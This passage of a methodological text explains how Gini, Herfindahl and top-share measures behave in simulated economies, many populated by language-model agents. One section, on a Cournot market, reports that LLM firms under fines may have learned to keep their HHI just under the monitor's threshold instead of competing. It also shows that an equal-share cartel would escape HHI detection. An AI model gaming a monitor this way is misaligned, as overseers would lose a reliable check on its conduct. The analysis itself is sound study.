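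Studies of shared resources usually turn the Gini coefficient upside down so that higher is better. The practice comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch and then discuss the results, after which the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months, and the equality score is

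e = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2n ΣRᵢ),

where Rᵢ is everything agent i has caught. This is 1 minus the ordinary coefficient, without the adjustment for group size. The lowest possible score is therefore 1/n, or 0.2 for GovSim's five agents and 0.25 for Borah's four.

Borah's 0.551 is therefore only 40 per cent of the way from the worst possible score to the best, although it looks slightly better than halfway to equality. The score is an average of five runs with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.087, which corresponds to an adjusted Gini coefficient between 0.48 and 0.71. Borah calculates the score from payoffs, which include an equal share of whatever is left in the pool each round. Like the flat grant above, this share makes payoffs more equal than the amounts the agents took for themselves.

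A group can score high on equality and still do badly. In GovSim, agents running on Claude-3 Haiku scored 91.0 out of 100 for equality, averaged over the fishing game and two equivalents with pastures and pollution. Yet they destroyed the resource in the first month of every run and took an average of only 20 units each. GPT-4o agents scored only slightly higher, at 94.4, but their resource lasted 9.3 months on average and they took 66 units each. Both models are old, but the point does not depend on them, because any agents that take equal amounts will score high on equality, even if they use up the resource immediately.

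An equality score can also fall partly because an agent joined late. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 and the average catch from 66.0 to 34.8. If all five agents had caught the same amount in every month they were present, a seven-month run would have given the newcomer four months' catch and the others seven, for a score of 92.5. The observed score is much lower, so unequal monthly catches must account for most of the drop.

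The measure's labels can also mislead. Piatti and colleagues call the score "(in)equality", and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the same formula as "Inequality", although 1 still means perfect equality. The latter paper describes flipping the value "when e is represented as inequality" before combining it with other measures into an overall score. Flipping the value of the formula as printed would reward the most unequal groups. Other studies omit the measure. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim without discussion between agents and reports only how long the resource lasts and how much the group harvests, so a run in which one agent took nearly everything could look the same as one with equal catches.

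### When a planner optimizes equality

So far the coefficient has only described economies after the fact. Some researchers instead give it to a planner, a program that sets taxes, as part of the goal. The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (2020), whose agents are not language models but neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, earning between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house. A fifth network sets income-tax rates ten times per run, and the program splits the revenue evenly among the agents. The planner's reward is

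welfare = (1 − G × n/(n − 1)) × total coins.

The first factor is equality adjusted for group size, although the same paper's results section loosely describes it as 1 minus the Gini index. For four agents, the two values can differ by as much as 0.25.

Substituting the rank formula into this product gives Σ 2(n − i)/(n − 1) × xᵢ, a weighted sum of the agents' coins, which is what the planner maximizes. With four agents, a coin counts 2 if the poorest has it, 1.33 and 0.67 for the next two, and 0 for the richest. The planner therefore gains nothing from extra output that stays with the richest agent, and would be indifferent to destroying some of it. If the richest of the five energy holders is cut from 80 units to 60 and the other 20 are destroyed, the total falls from 200 to 180, equality rises from 0.55 to 0.61, and the product stays at 110. Without the adjustment, each of those 20 units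 would count 0.2 and destroying them would lower the score slightly, so the adjustment changes what an optimizer will do.

The planner gave up fairly little output to raise equality. Compared with an untaxed market, equality rose by 47 per cent and total output fell by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent. Output could have fallen by 32 per cent before the product dropped below its untaxed level. The planner also beat the Saez formula, a standard result from the economics of optimal taxation, by 16 per cent.

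A planner rewarded only for equality would have no reason to stop there. The experimenters also tried complete redistribution, which produced near-perfect equality but very low output. Output was low because, if four agents share all income equally, each keeps a quarter of every coin it earns but does all the work of earning it. With 100 agents, each would keep a hundredth.

High taxes can also hurt the agents they are meant to help. In *The AI Economist*, a later version of the same project, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) examined a tax bracket that only the most skilled builder reached. When the rate rose, that agent bought less wood and stone, prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling. Agents also learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years to reduce their tax bills. The new planner still improved on the Saez formula, by 12 per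 cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set tax rates over 120 simulated months for 50 households, which are also language-model agents. The score is again adjusted equality times productivity, with productivity defined as average wealth. The planner's prompt describes the economy and asks it to balance equality and productivity, but the planner isn't trained on the score. It outperformed the Saez formula, a copy of US federal taxes and an untaxed market. Its adjusted equality settled between 0.6 and 0.75, which corresponds to ordinary Gini coefficients of about 0.25 to 0.39.

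The untaxed market always had the highest output in the AI Economist. Surprisingly, it had the lowest in TaxAgent, with unemployment above 10 per cent. The rules of the two economies probably explain the difference. AI Economist agents earn coins by building houses, which an outside market always buys, so lower taxes lead to more work and more coins. In TaxAgent, household spending affects prices and wages, and redistribution may keep demand up. How greater equality affects output therefore depends on the simulated economy as much as on the planner.

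*LLM Economist* (2025) also uses a language model as the planner, without retraining it. The planner's tax rates raised a measure of social welfare by 93 per cent over US rates, while a search over variations on the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. A single welfare percentage does not show how much of the gain came from more output and how much from dividing it differently.

Studies without language models give mixed evidence on whether the trade-off between equality and total wealth is unavoidable. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) simulates 10,000 agents whose wealth grows randomly, and final wealth falls steadily as taxes push the Gini coefficient down. In one version of the model, higher taxes do not consistently move the coefficient in one direction. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) trained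 a program to hand out resources from a common pool to human players. The program received no reward for equality, but the games that produced more were also more equal. It gave less when the pool was low and shared more evenly as the pool recovered, which kept more players contributing.

Because the trade-off between output and inequality varies so much, reporting them separately is more informative than multiplying them together. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) reports each separately, along with the number of years each simulated economy lasted, up to a maximum of 300. The duration matters because runs stop early if assets or inequality pass set limits. A low Gini coefficient from an economy that failed after 20 years is not comparable with the same coefficient from one that ran for all 300.

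## Computing the Herfindahl index and top shares

Unlike the Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index, or HHI, halves when every agent is duplicated. It is the sum of the squared shares, where agent i's share is sᵢ = xᵢ/S:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

For the five agents with 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 units of energy, the shares are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, so H = 0.285. Economists usually express the shares as percentages, which multiplies H by 10,000 and gives 2,850. The full name is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index because Hirschman introduced it in 1945, before Herfindahl (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

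The index H is also the probability that two units of energy, drawn at random with replacement, belong to the same agent. It ranges from 1/n, when n agents own equal amounts, to 1, when one agent owns everything.

The reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of holders with equal shares that would give the same index. It is 3.5 for the five agents and 7.0 for their doubled version. Because it is a count, it is easier to interpret than the index. The next section uses it for large teams of reasoning agents.

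Squaring the shares gives the largest holders most of the weight. The richest of the five agents holds 40 per cent of the energy but contributes 56 per cent of the index, while the poorest contributes less than 1 per cent. Omitting a few small holders therefore changes the index little, but an error in the largest share can change it a great deal. In an extreme case from Akimitsu's figures for the computer-chip industry, one company does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging for AI chips. That share alone contributes 0.9² = 0.81, or 8,100 on the 10,000-point scale, which is the entire index Akimitsu reports for that market.

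### How group size enters the index

The index combines the number of holders with the inequality among them. To separate the two, let μ be the mean holding and σ the standard deviation. The sum of the squared holdings is n(μ² + σ²), and the squared total is n²μ². Dividing the first by the second gives

H = (1 + CV²)/n,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ/μ. For the five agents, CV² is 0.425 and H is 1.425/5 = 0.285.

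The standard deviation here divides by n. Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 by default, which would give 0.306 for the same five agents. The error shrinks as the number of agents grows, but simulated societies are often small.

The identity also shows that agents with nothing don't affect the HHI. Adding them raises both n and CV², and the two effects cancel exactly. In the earlier example of ten agents, four of which had died with nothing, the Gini coefficient was 0.30 for the survivors and 0.58 for everyone. The HHI is 0.215 in both cases, or 4.7 effective holders, so a researcher who uses it doesn't have to decide whether to include the dead agents. The drawback is that an economy of six agents has the same HHI as one in which those six own everything and thousands of others own nothing.

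Some researchers rescale the index to run from 0 to 1 for any group size, using (H − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n). The rescaled version depends on the number of agents with nothing, so researchers must again decide which agents to include.

### Disagreements with the Gini coefficient

If two agents each own half the total, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 0.5. If ten agents out of 100 own equal amounts and the other 90 own nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.9 and the HHI is 0.1. The second economy is far more unequal, but its HHI is lower because no agent owns more than a tenth of the total.

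The two indices can also disagree when the number of agents stays the same. Suppose four agents hold 8 units between them, divided either as 1, 1, 1 and 5 or as 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5.

| | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| HHI | 0.438 | 0.391 |
| Effective number of holders | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Share of the richest agent | 62.5% | 43.75% |
| Share of the richest two | 75% | 87.5% |
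| Share of the poorest two | 25% | 12.5% |

The Gini coefficients are equal because the Lorenz curves cross and enclose the same area. The HHI is higher for the first economy, which has one dominant holder. The top share is the fraction of the total held by the richest k agents, and its ranking of the two economies reverses between k = 1 and k = 2. A researcher who chooses k after seeing the data can therefore choose which economy appears more concentrated. If the units were votes under majority rule, the agent with 5 of the 8 would control every decision.

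The indices disagree because they respond differently to transfers. When t units move from an agent with x units to one with y, the HHI falls by 2t(x − y − t)/S². The size of this fall depends on the gap between the two holdings, whereas the change in the Gini coefficient depends on the number of ranks between them. Among the five agents, moving 5 units from the agent with 60 to the agent with 30 lowers the HHI by 0.0063, and moving 5 from the agent with 80 to the agent with 60 lowers it by 0.0038. Each transfer lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.01.

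In the earlier society of 100 agents, a tiny transfer between two agents 40 ranks apart in the crowded middle changed the Gini coefficient 40 times as much as the same transfer between the two richest. The HHI instead changes 50 times as much for the transfer between the two richest, because their holdings differ by 500 credits and the middle pair's differ by only 10. The HHI is therefore better than the Gini coefficient for detecting changes at the top, but it is poor at detecting changes among everyone else.

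Debts also distort the HHI. In the earlier example, where one agent has 100 credits and the other is 90 credits in debt, the "shares" are 10 and −9, and the HHI is 181, far above its normal maximum of 1.

### Why the 1,800 threshold does not carry over

US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is equivalent to about 5.6 equal-sized firms. The guidelines date from 2023, and the FTC announced in February 2025 that they remain in effect.

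The threshold is part of a test for mergers. If firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger between firms with 5 and 10 per cent of a market adds 100 points. The guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

The threshold is misleading for small simulations. Five agents with equal holdings have an HHI of 2,000, so the five fishers in GovSim would count as "highly concentrated" even if they all caught the same amount. The minimum HHI for Borah's four agents is 2,500.

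The reason for the threshold also doesn't apply to many simulations. Regulators worry about concentration because a seller with few rivals may be able to raise prices, and they worry less if new firms can easily enter and undercut it. When a fixed group of agents harvests a shared lake, there are no prices or new entrants. One agent's large share may still be a problem there, but evidence about mergers between firms gives no reason to put the threshold at 1,800 rather than 1,200 or 4,000.

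Even in real markets, a high HHI does not prove that a firm has power over prices. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Measured concentration also depends on how one defines the market. Akimitsu reports that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell.

### Concentrated requests in a freight market

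Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market with prices but no new entrants. Fifty language-model agents each ship one load a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 trucking companies. Each agent reads a list of candidates with their prices, customer ratings and sizes, and ranks its top three. The load goes to its highest-ranked company with room left that day. A company that receives more requests than it can handle raises its price the next day by a fixed formula.

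The study's main measure of concentration is a top share, not the HHI. It is the fraction of first choices that go to the three most popular companies, with the weight of each choice falling by 5 per cent a day. Equal popularity would give 0.15. Random choices give 0.18, because chance alone makes some companies more popular than others.

When GPT-5.4-mini agents saw longer lists of candidates, this share rose from 0.26 to 0.43. Most of the increase came between 10 and 15 candidates. Gemini 3.5 Flash agents reached 0.51 with all 20 companies on the list, but Claude Haiku 4.5 agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every list length.

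Some of the increase is mechanical. With three random candidates per list, about 60 per cent of lists contain none of the three most popular companies, so those companies can receive only about 40 per cent of first choices even if every agent chooses one whenever it is listed. Longer lists remove this ceiling. Ezaki and colleagues also found that the first day's favourite benefited from appearing on more lists, not from a stronger preference for it. As lists grew, the proportion choosing it among agents that saw it fell from 57 to 14 per cent.

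Showing each company's remaining capacity had the opposite effect, lowering the top-three share. Ezaki and colleagues report a reduction of 0.15 in their summary but 0.17 in their detailed results, where the share falls from 0.46 to 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.12 to 0.23). They used the HHI to find when the change happened. On the first day, the HHI of requests was 0.31 without the capacity information and 0.11 with it, equivalent to 3.2 and 9.1 effective companies. The information therefore kept agents from crowding onto one company from the start.

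Part of the gap between 9.1 and 20 comes from having only fifty requests. When N independent choices follow a distribution whose true index is H, the measured index averages H + (1 − H)/N. Fifty uniformly random choices among 20 companies therefore give an average index of 0.069 instead of 0.05, which corresponds to an effective number of 14.5 companies. Agents with the capacity information came fairly close to that.

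These figures are based on requests, and a company cannot turn every request into income. The most requested company on the first day received up to 38 of the 50 requests, but companies in this market can carry only 27 to 70 tons a day, or roughly two to four average loads. When Ezaki and colleagues calculated concentration from completed loads instead, the conditions differed less but ranked in the same order.

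Concentration hurt shippers because crowding raised prices and left loads unserved. The harm did not come from market power, since the companies follow a pricing formula and never try to exploit their popularity. With the capacity information, shippers' average surplus (the value of a delivery minus its price, with a penalty for unserved loads) rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The same HHI could come with a very different loss under a different pricing formula.

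### Concentration above an equilibrium

Some markets would be concentrated even if every firm competed. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the concentration that competition would produce. They use a Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model firms make the same two goods. One firm's costs are 40 per unit for the first good and 50 for the second, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

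The benchmark is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the outputs at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own production alone. It differs from perfect competition, in which firms have no influence over the price. With the study's demand formula, the cheaper producer of each good makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. Their shares are 64 and 36 per cent, so the HHI is 0.537. The researchers then calculate

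HHI excess = (observed HHI − equilibrium HHI) ÷ equilibrium HHI.

A monopoly in each good gives an excess of 0.86, the highest possible value in this market. The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each.

| Condition | HHI excess | Equivalent HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| A written ban on collusion in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
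| Monitoring, with warnings, fines and suspensions | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

The last two columns follow from the equilibrium value of 0.537. The study's profit figures support that value because they imply that the two firms together earn 2,889 per round at equilibrium, which is exactly what these costs and this demand formula produce.

Fines worked much better than a written ban, but the monitoring program tracks the HHI, and firms cannot get relief from fines until it falls to 0.65 or below. The average HHI of 0.63 is just under that limit, so firms may have learned to meet the HHI threshold rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any fixed threshold.

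The index can also miss collusion. Suppose each firm agreed to make 27.5 units of each good. The price would rise from 63.3 to 72.5 and each firm's profit from 1,444 to about 1,512 per round. But the firms would have equal shares, so the HHI would be 0.5, below its equilibrium value. The study's grading scheme would put this cartel in its lowest category, "No evidence".

It can also be a mistake to take a high HHI as a sign of high prices. The study copies its market from Lin and colleagues (2024), whose firms often settled on outputs of about 80 and 5 units of a good. The HHI at those outputs is 0.89, close to a monopoly's. But the total, 85 units, is more than the 73.3 that the firms would make in equilibrium, so buyers would pay 57.5 per unit instead of 63.3.

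The HHI also depends on how the market is defined. If one firm makes 80 units of good A and 5 of good B, and the other makes 5 of A and 80 of B, each makes 85 units in total. The HHI for total output is then 0.5, the lowest possible value for two firms. The index has to be calculated separately for each good to show that the firms have divided the market.

### Comparing shares with a target

One can also check whether each holder has the share it ought to have. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who sent factual questions to competing AI systems. A user became more likely to return to a system after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one. Six systems competed for 100 rounds of five questions each, and then a seventh joined for another 100.

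The researchers set each system's target share in proportion to its score on a standard test of the same questions. They propose two measures of departure from the target: the largest amount by which any system exceeds its target share, and the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares. If every target is 1/n, this sum equals H − 1/n, so the HHI in effect measures distance from equal shares.

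The paper reports two scenarios, in which the late entrant was either Qwen3, the strongest system on the test, or DeepSeek V3.2, an average one. The HHI values in the table come from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from the shares it reports.

| | Before Qwen3 joins | After | Before DeepSeek joins | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,941 | 2,430 | 3,177 | 3,789 |
| HHI if every system had its target share | 1,908 | 1,800 | 2,158 | 1,800 |
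| Largest excess over a target, in percentage points | 3.1 | 9.0 | 18.3 | 28.9 |
| Sum of squared gaps (10,000-point scale) | 43 | 219 | 445 | 1,011 |

Kim and colleagues report an excess of 22.7 points for the third column, but the correct figure is 18.3. They compared the six systems with targets meant for seven.

The HHI rose in both scenarios when a competitor was added, although it would have fallen if systems had received their target shares. In the first scenario, the newcomer took 36 per cent of the questions while the previous leader, Kimi K2.5, kept its 29.4 per cent, so most of the loss fell on the weaker systems. In the second, the newcomer took 12 per cent, close to its target, but Qwen3's share still grew from 51.6 to 57.8 per cent.

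The HHI cannot replace a comparison with targets because it does not depend on which system holds which share. In the first column, the actual index is almost the same as the target index, although Llama 3.3 had 4.3 points less than its target and GPT-OSS had 3.1 points more.

A target also needs a justification. The fully merit-based market has an HHI of 1,800, at the US threshold, because some systems are much better than others. Users would also get more correct answers if they all chose Qwen3 than if shares were proportional. The average test score of the chosen systems, weighted by use, would be 37.5 with the target shares, compared with 47.7 in the most concentrated market in the table.

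These results illustrate the measures, but they are weaker evidence of how AI markets behave. Every share is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, or one question in 500, so each column probably comes from a single run. With only ten users, one user's early luck could also affect the totals.

### Top shares on AITRAP

Top shares are the easiest measures of concentration to explain and need the least data, because they require only the holdings of the top k agents and the total. They also leave out the most information, because a transfer among the top k agents, or among all the others, does not change them. Their minimum value depends on group size, since the top k of n agents always hold at least k/n of the total. For 22 agents, the minimum is 18 per cent for the top four and 45 per cent for the top ten.

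Changes in a top share can depend on how many agents it includes. On AITRAP, a platform where 22 language-model agents earn credits for steps of reasoning, the top four agents' share of activity scores fell from 97.2 per cent on 19 October 2026 to 49.4 per cent on 25 October, but the top ten's share was still 92 to 93 per cent. Lei and Lei conclude that the pattern of concentration changed but activity remained concentrated.

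There is no top-ten share or Gini coefficient from before the change, but the top four agents' 97.2 per cent share puts limits on both. Concentration would have been lowest if the top four had equal scores and the other 18 agents shared the remaining 2.8 per cent equally. In that case, the top ten would have held 98.1 per cent, and the Gini coefficient would have been 0.79. The same reasoning gives a range for the HHI after the change.

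| Activity scores | 19 October | 25 October |
|---|---|---|
| Top-4 share | 97.2% | 49.4% |
| Top-10 share | at least 98.1% | 92–93% |
| Gini coefficient | at least 0.79 | 0.58 |
| HHI | at least 0.236 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Effective number of agents | at most 4.2 | about 8 to 11 |

The top ten's share therefore fell by at least 5 percentage points, and the effective number of agents at least roughly doubled. The Gini coefficient also fell, and its bootstrap interval for the later period, 0.41 to 0.72, lies entirely below the earlier minimum. Activity spread from about four agents to about ten, while the other 12 still accounted for only 7 or 8 per cent of it.

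The cause is unclear because the platform changed several rules at nearly the same time. On 19 October it replaced daily tax rates of 0, 50, 95 and 98 per cent with rates of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Two days later it raised the rewards for several kinds of step, including those that combine or rebuild lines of reasoning. The same update changed how some agents choose their next action, which had previously followed a fixed rule that favoured extending an existing line.

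The tax change is the least likely explanation, since it lowered the top rate and made the smallest earners pay tax for the first time. Lei and Lei suggest that taxes still held back agents that write many steps, while agents whose steps others build on kept their full returns. This might explain why the top four's share fell and the top ten's mostly did not. But the new rewards or the new selection rule could have produced the same pattern. If the selection rule did, the platform's code spread the activity, not the agents' decisions.

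The study's first author created and operates AITRAP, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The two top-four shares are hard to check because the authors copied both from the live platform and did not archive the underlying data. They did archive snapshots from 22 to 24 October, after the rule changes.

The choice of what to count matters as much for top shares as for the Gini coefficient, because the top four agents by score are not necessarily the top four by steps. On 25 October, the agent with the highest score had written 33,952 steps, about 35 per cent of the platform's total. The agent in second place had nearly the same score with 2,928 steps. Another agent scored 7,782 with 8 steps, and one with 3,533 steps scored 178.

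With only 22 agents, the difference between the Gini coefficients for scores (0.58) and steps (0.745) is uncertain. The bootstrap interval for steps, 0.57 to 0.84, overlaps the interval for scores. Overlap alone cannot show whether the coefficients differ, because both describe the same agents. A better test would bootstrap the difference, computing both coefficients from each resample of the agents.

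## Fitting a distribution to agents' wealth

The Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index and top shares describe the holdings of one set of agents. A fitted distribution is a formula for how common holdings of each size are. Unlike those measures, it lets researchers predict how large the largest holding would be in a bigger society, and its shape may indicate what process made some agents richer than others.

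The prediction matters because distributions with the same Gini coefficient can differ greatly in how much the richest agents hold. The three distributions in this table all have a coefficient of 0.5. For each group size, the table gives the holding that an average of one agent in the group exceeds, as a multiple of the mean.

| | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Share of the richest 1% |
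|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 5.6% |
| Log-normal | 3.0 | 5.8 | 12 | 22 | 8.5% |
| Power law | 2.5 | 7.2 | 33 | 155 | 22% |

Among 10,000 agents, the richest would hold about 9 times the mean under one formula and 155 times under another. Among 20 agents, the two formulas give nearly the same multiple, so the balances of 20 agents provide very little evidence about which formula is right.

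### Four shapes and the processes behind them

In an exponential distribution, the share of agents holding more than x is e^(−x/μ), where μ is the mean. Random exchange, in which two agents pool their money and split it at a random point, produces this distribution. For example, agents with 30 and 10 credits might leave with 8 and 32. *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) explains why the distribution is exponential. If two agents' balances are independent, the probability of finding them with m₁ and m₂ is the product of the probabilities for each balance. But trading preserves only the sum m₁ + m₂, so at equilibrium the probability should depend only on that sum. Only an exponential function meets both conditions.

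The Lorenz curve of an exponential distribution is L(u) = u + (1 − u) ln(1 − u), as Yakovenko notes in *Statistical Mechanics of Money, Income, and Wealth*. The area under it is 1/4, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. For a group of n agents, the average Gini coefficient is slightly lower, (n − 1)/(2n), or 0.475 for 20 agents. This inequality arises even though no agent in the economy has any advantage and all of them can start with the same amount.

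The result holds for any starting distribution and many transfer rules, if each trade is as likely to run backwards as forwards (*Applications of statistical mechanics to economics*, 2012). If agents instead hold back a fixed fraction of their money from each trade, the distribution has a hump and fewer very poor agents, like a gamma distribution. If that fraction varies at random from agent to agent, the richest agents follow a power law, according to *Statistical mechanics of money, debt, and energy consumption* (2010). With the larger trading groups in Banerjee's model, the distribution is flatter and has fewer rich agents. All these models leave out most of what happens in a market, and *Colloquium* (2009), a review of the field, calls the market they represent "rather primitive".

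Wealth has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. This arises when wealth is repeatedly multiplied by random factors. *Competition and Investment Model of Wealth Distribution* (Ono and Ishida, 2025) simulates an investment game in which an agent's wealth grows by a fixed proportion with probability one half and otherwise stays the same. Each success adds the same amount to the logarithm, and the sum of many independent random steps approximately follows a bell curve. The curve widens with each round, so inequality rises the longer the game lasts. With growth of 10 per cent per success, the Gini coefficient works out to about 0.26 after 100 rounds and 0.50 after 400.

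A power law, also called a Pareto distribution, has the form

share of agents above x = (x/x_min)^(−a),

where x_min is the smallest holding to which the formula applies. Doubling x always divides the share by the same number, however rich the agents already are. One process that yields it is steady growth interrupted by replacement. Suppose every agent's holding grows by 5 per cent a round, and every agent has a 5.5 per cent chance per round of dying and giving way to a newcomer with the starting amount. The fraction of agents that have lasted k rounds is 0.945^k, and they hold at least 1.05^k times the starting amount. Eliminating k gives a power law with a = −ln 0.945 ÷ ln 1.05 = 1.16.

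A truncated power law multiplies the density, which is the relative frequency of each size, by an exponential factor:

density ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c).

The distribution behaves like a power law well below x_c, and above x_c large values quickly become rare. The same growth process would produce something similar if a limit, such as a finite stock of resources, slowed the growth of the richest agents' wealth.

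A good fit does not identify the process that produced the distribution, because different processes can give the same shape. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) shows British wealth data that look exponential up to about £100,000 and follow a power law above that. A common explanation is that most people accumulate wealth by adding wages, while the rich own assets that grow in proportion to their value. But random exchange, without any wages, would also explain the exponential part. In a simulation, the researcher can change the suspected rule and see whether the shape changes.

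### What a Pareto tail implies

The exponent a determines both the top shares and the Gini coefficient. Rank the agents from the richest down, and let q be the fraction of agents at or above a given rank. Solving the power law for x gives the holding at that rank, x_min q^(−1/a). The richest fraction p therefore holds

∫₀ᵖ q^(−1/a) dq ÷ ∫₀¹ q^(−1/a) dq = p^(1 − 1/a).

The poorest fraction u holds the rest, so the Lorenz curve is L(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(1 − 1/a). The area under it is 1 − a/(2a − 1), and

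G = 1 − 2 × area = 2a/(2a − 1) − 1 = 1/(2a − 1).

With a = 1.16, the richest 20 per cent hold 0.2^0.138 = 80 per cent of the total, which is the 80–20 rule associated with the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The richest 1 per cent hold 53 per cent, and the Gini coefficient is 1/1.32 = 0.76.

Both formulas require a > 1, because the mean is infinite when a is 1 or below. Newman (2005) explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that any actual sample still has a finite mean, but that mean keeps growing as the sample gets larger. For agents' wealth, this happens because larger sets of agents contain ever more extreme holdings.

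Published Pareto exponents follow two conventions. Some sources report a, and others report α = a + 1, where the density falls as x^(−α). For the 80–20 rule, Wagner gives a = 1.16 and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives α = 2.16, and both are right. A reader who mistook 2.16 for a would calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.30 instead of 0.76.

### The fitting procedure

The standard method comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It has four steps:

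1. Choose the lower cutoff x_min. Few data sets follow a power law throughout, so the fit should cover only the largest values. For each possible cutoff, fit a power law to the values above it and find the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. Keep the cutoff with the smallest distance.
2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above the cutoff, α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min), with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n.
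3. Test the fit. Generate many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. Repeat the first two steps on each, and count how often its KS distance exceeds the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this fraction, the p-value, is 0.1 or less.
4. Compare rivals. Fit a log-normal, an exponential and other candidates to the same values, and take the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods. Its sign shows which formula fits better, and a second test shows whether chance could have produced that sign.

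The third step is necessary because the second gives an estimate whether or not the data follow a power law. For the five agents with 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 units of energy, the formula gives α = 1.88 with a cutoff of 10, which implies an infinite mean, and α = 2.38 with a cutoff of 20, which implies a finite one. Neither estimate is evidence of a power law. As *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out, the estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean, so any other sample with the same cutoff and geometric mean would give the same estimate.

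Counts of posts or trades need a different estimator because they are whole numbers. When Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and a minimum value of 1, the formula above gave an estimate of 4.46 for α, while the version for whole numbers gave 2.49.

The full procedure changed the result for the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans in 2003. Newman fitted a power law to those above $600 million and got α = 2.09. Clauset and colleagues chose a cutoff of about $900 million for the same list and got 2.3. By the formula for top shares, the richest fifth of the people above the cutoff would hold 88 per cent of that group's wealth under the first estimate and 69 per cent under the second. The goodness-of-fit test then rejected the power law, with a p-value of 0.00.

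### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Many papers skip the tests and plot the share of agents with wealth above x against x on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −a, but almost any other distribution also looks roughly straight over a short enough range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, all starting at 15, and all three plots looked roughly straight. The exponential sample would typically run from 15 to only about 52, too short a range for its curvature to stand out.

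Fitting a line by least squares adds further errors. On data with a true α of 2.5, a line through the logarithm of an ordinary histogram gave an estimate of about 1.4 or 1.5, and the calculated standard errors were too small to reflect the error. Lines through the cumulative plot gave closer estimates, from 2.37 to 2.57. A high r², the usual measure of how well a line fits, does not show that the data follow a power law, since data from other distributions can also produce one.

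Even the full procedure often can't identify which distribution fits best. Of 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but Clauset and colleagues found the evidence fully convincing for only one, the frequencies of English words. They could rule out a log-normal for only one data set. Ono and Ishida had the same difficulty with 1,000 simulated agents that both compete in pairs and invest. They also averaged 100 runs rank by rank before testing, which smooths out random scatter that the test allows for, so a fit can pass too easily.

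### Power laws among reasoning agents

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) makes the largest claim of this kind about language-model agents. Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million events in teams of 8 to 512 agents that worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. An agent can delegate part of a task, revise or contradict another agent's claim, or merge several claims into one. All the steps that follow from one initial claim form a cascade. They report that the sizes of cascades and of four kinds of event follow truncated power laws, with density exponents between 2 and 3.

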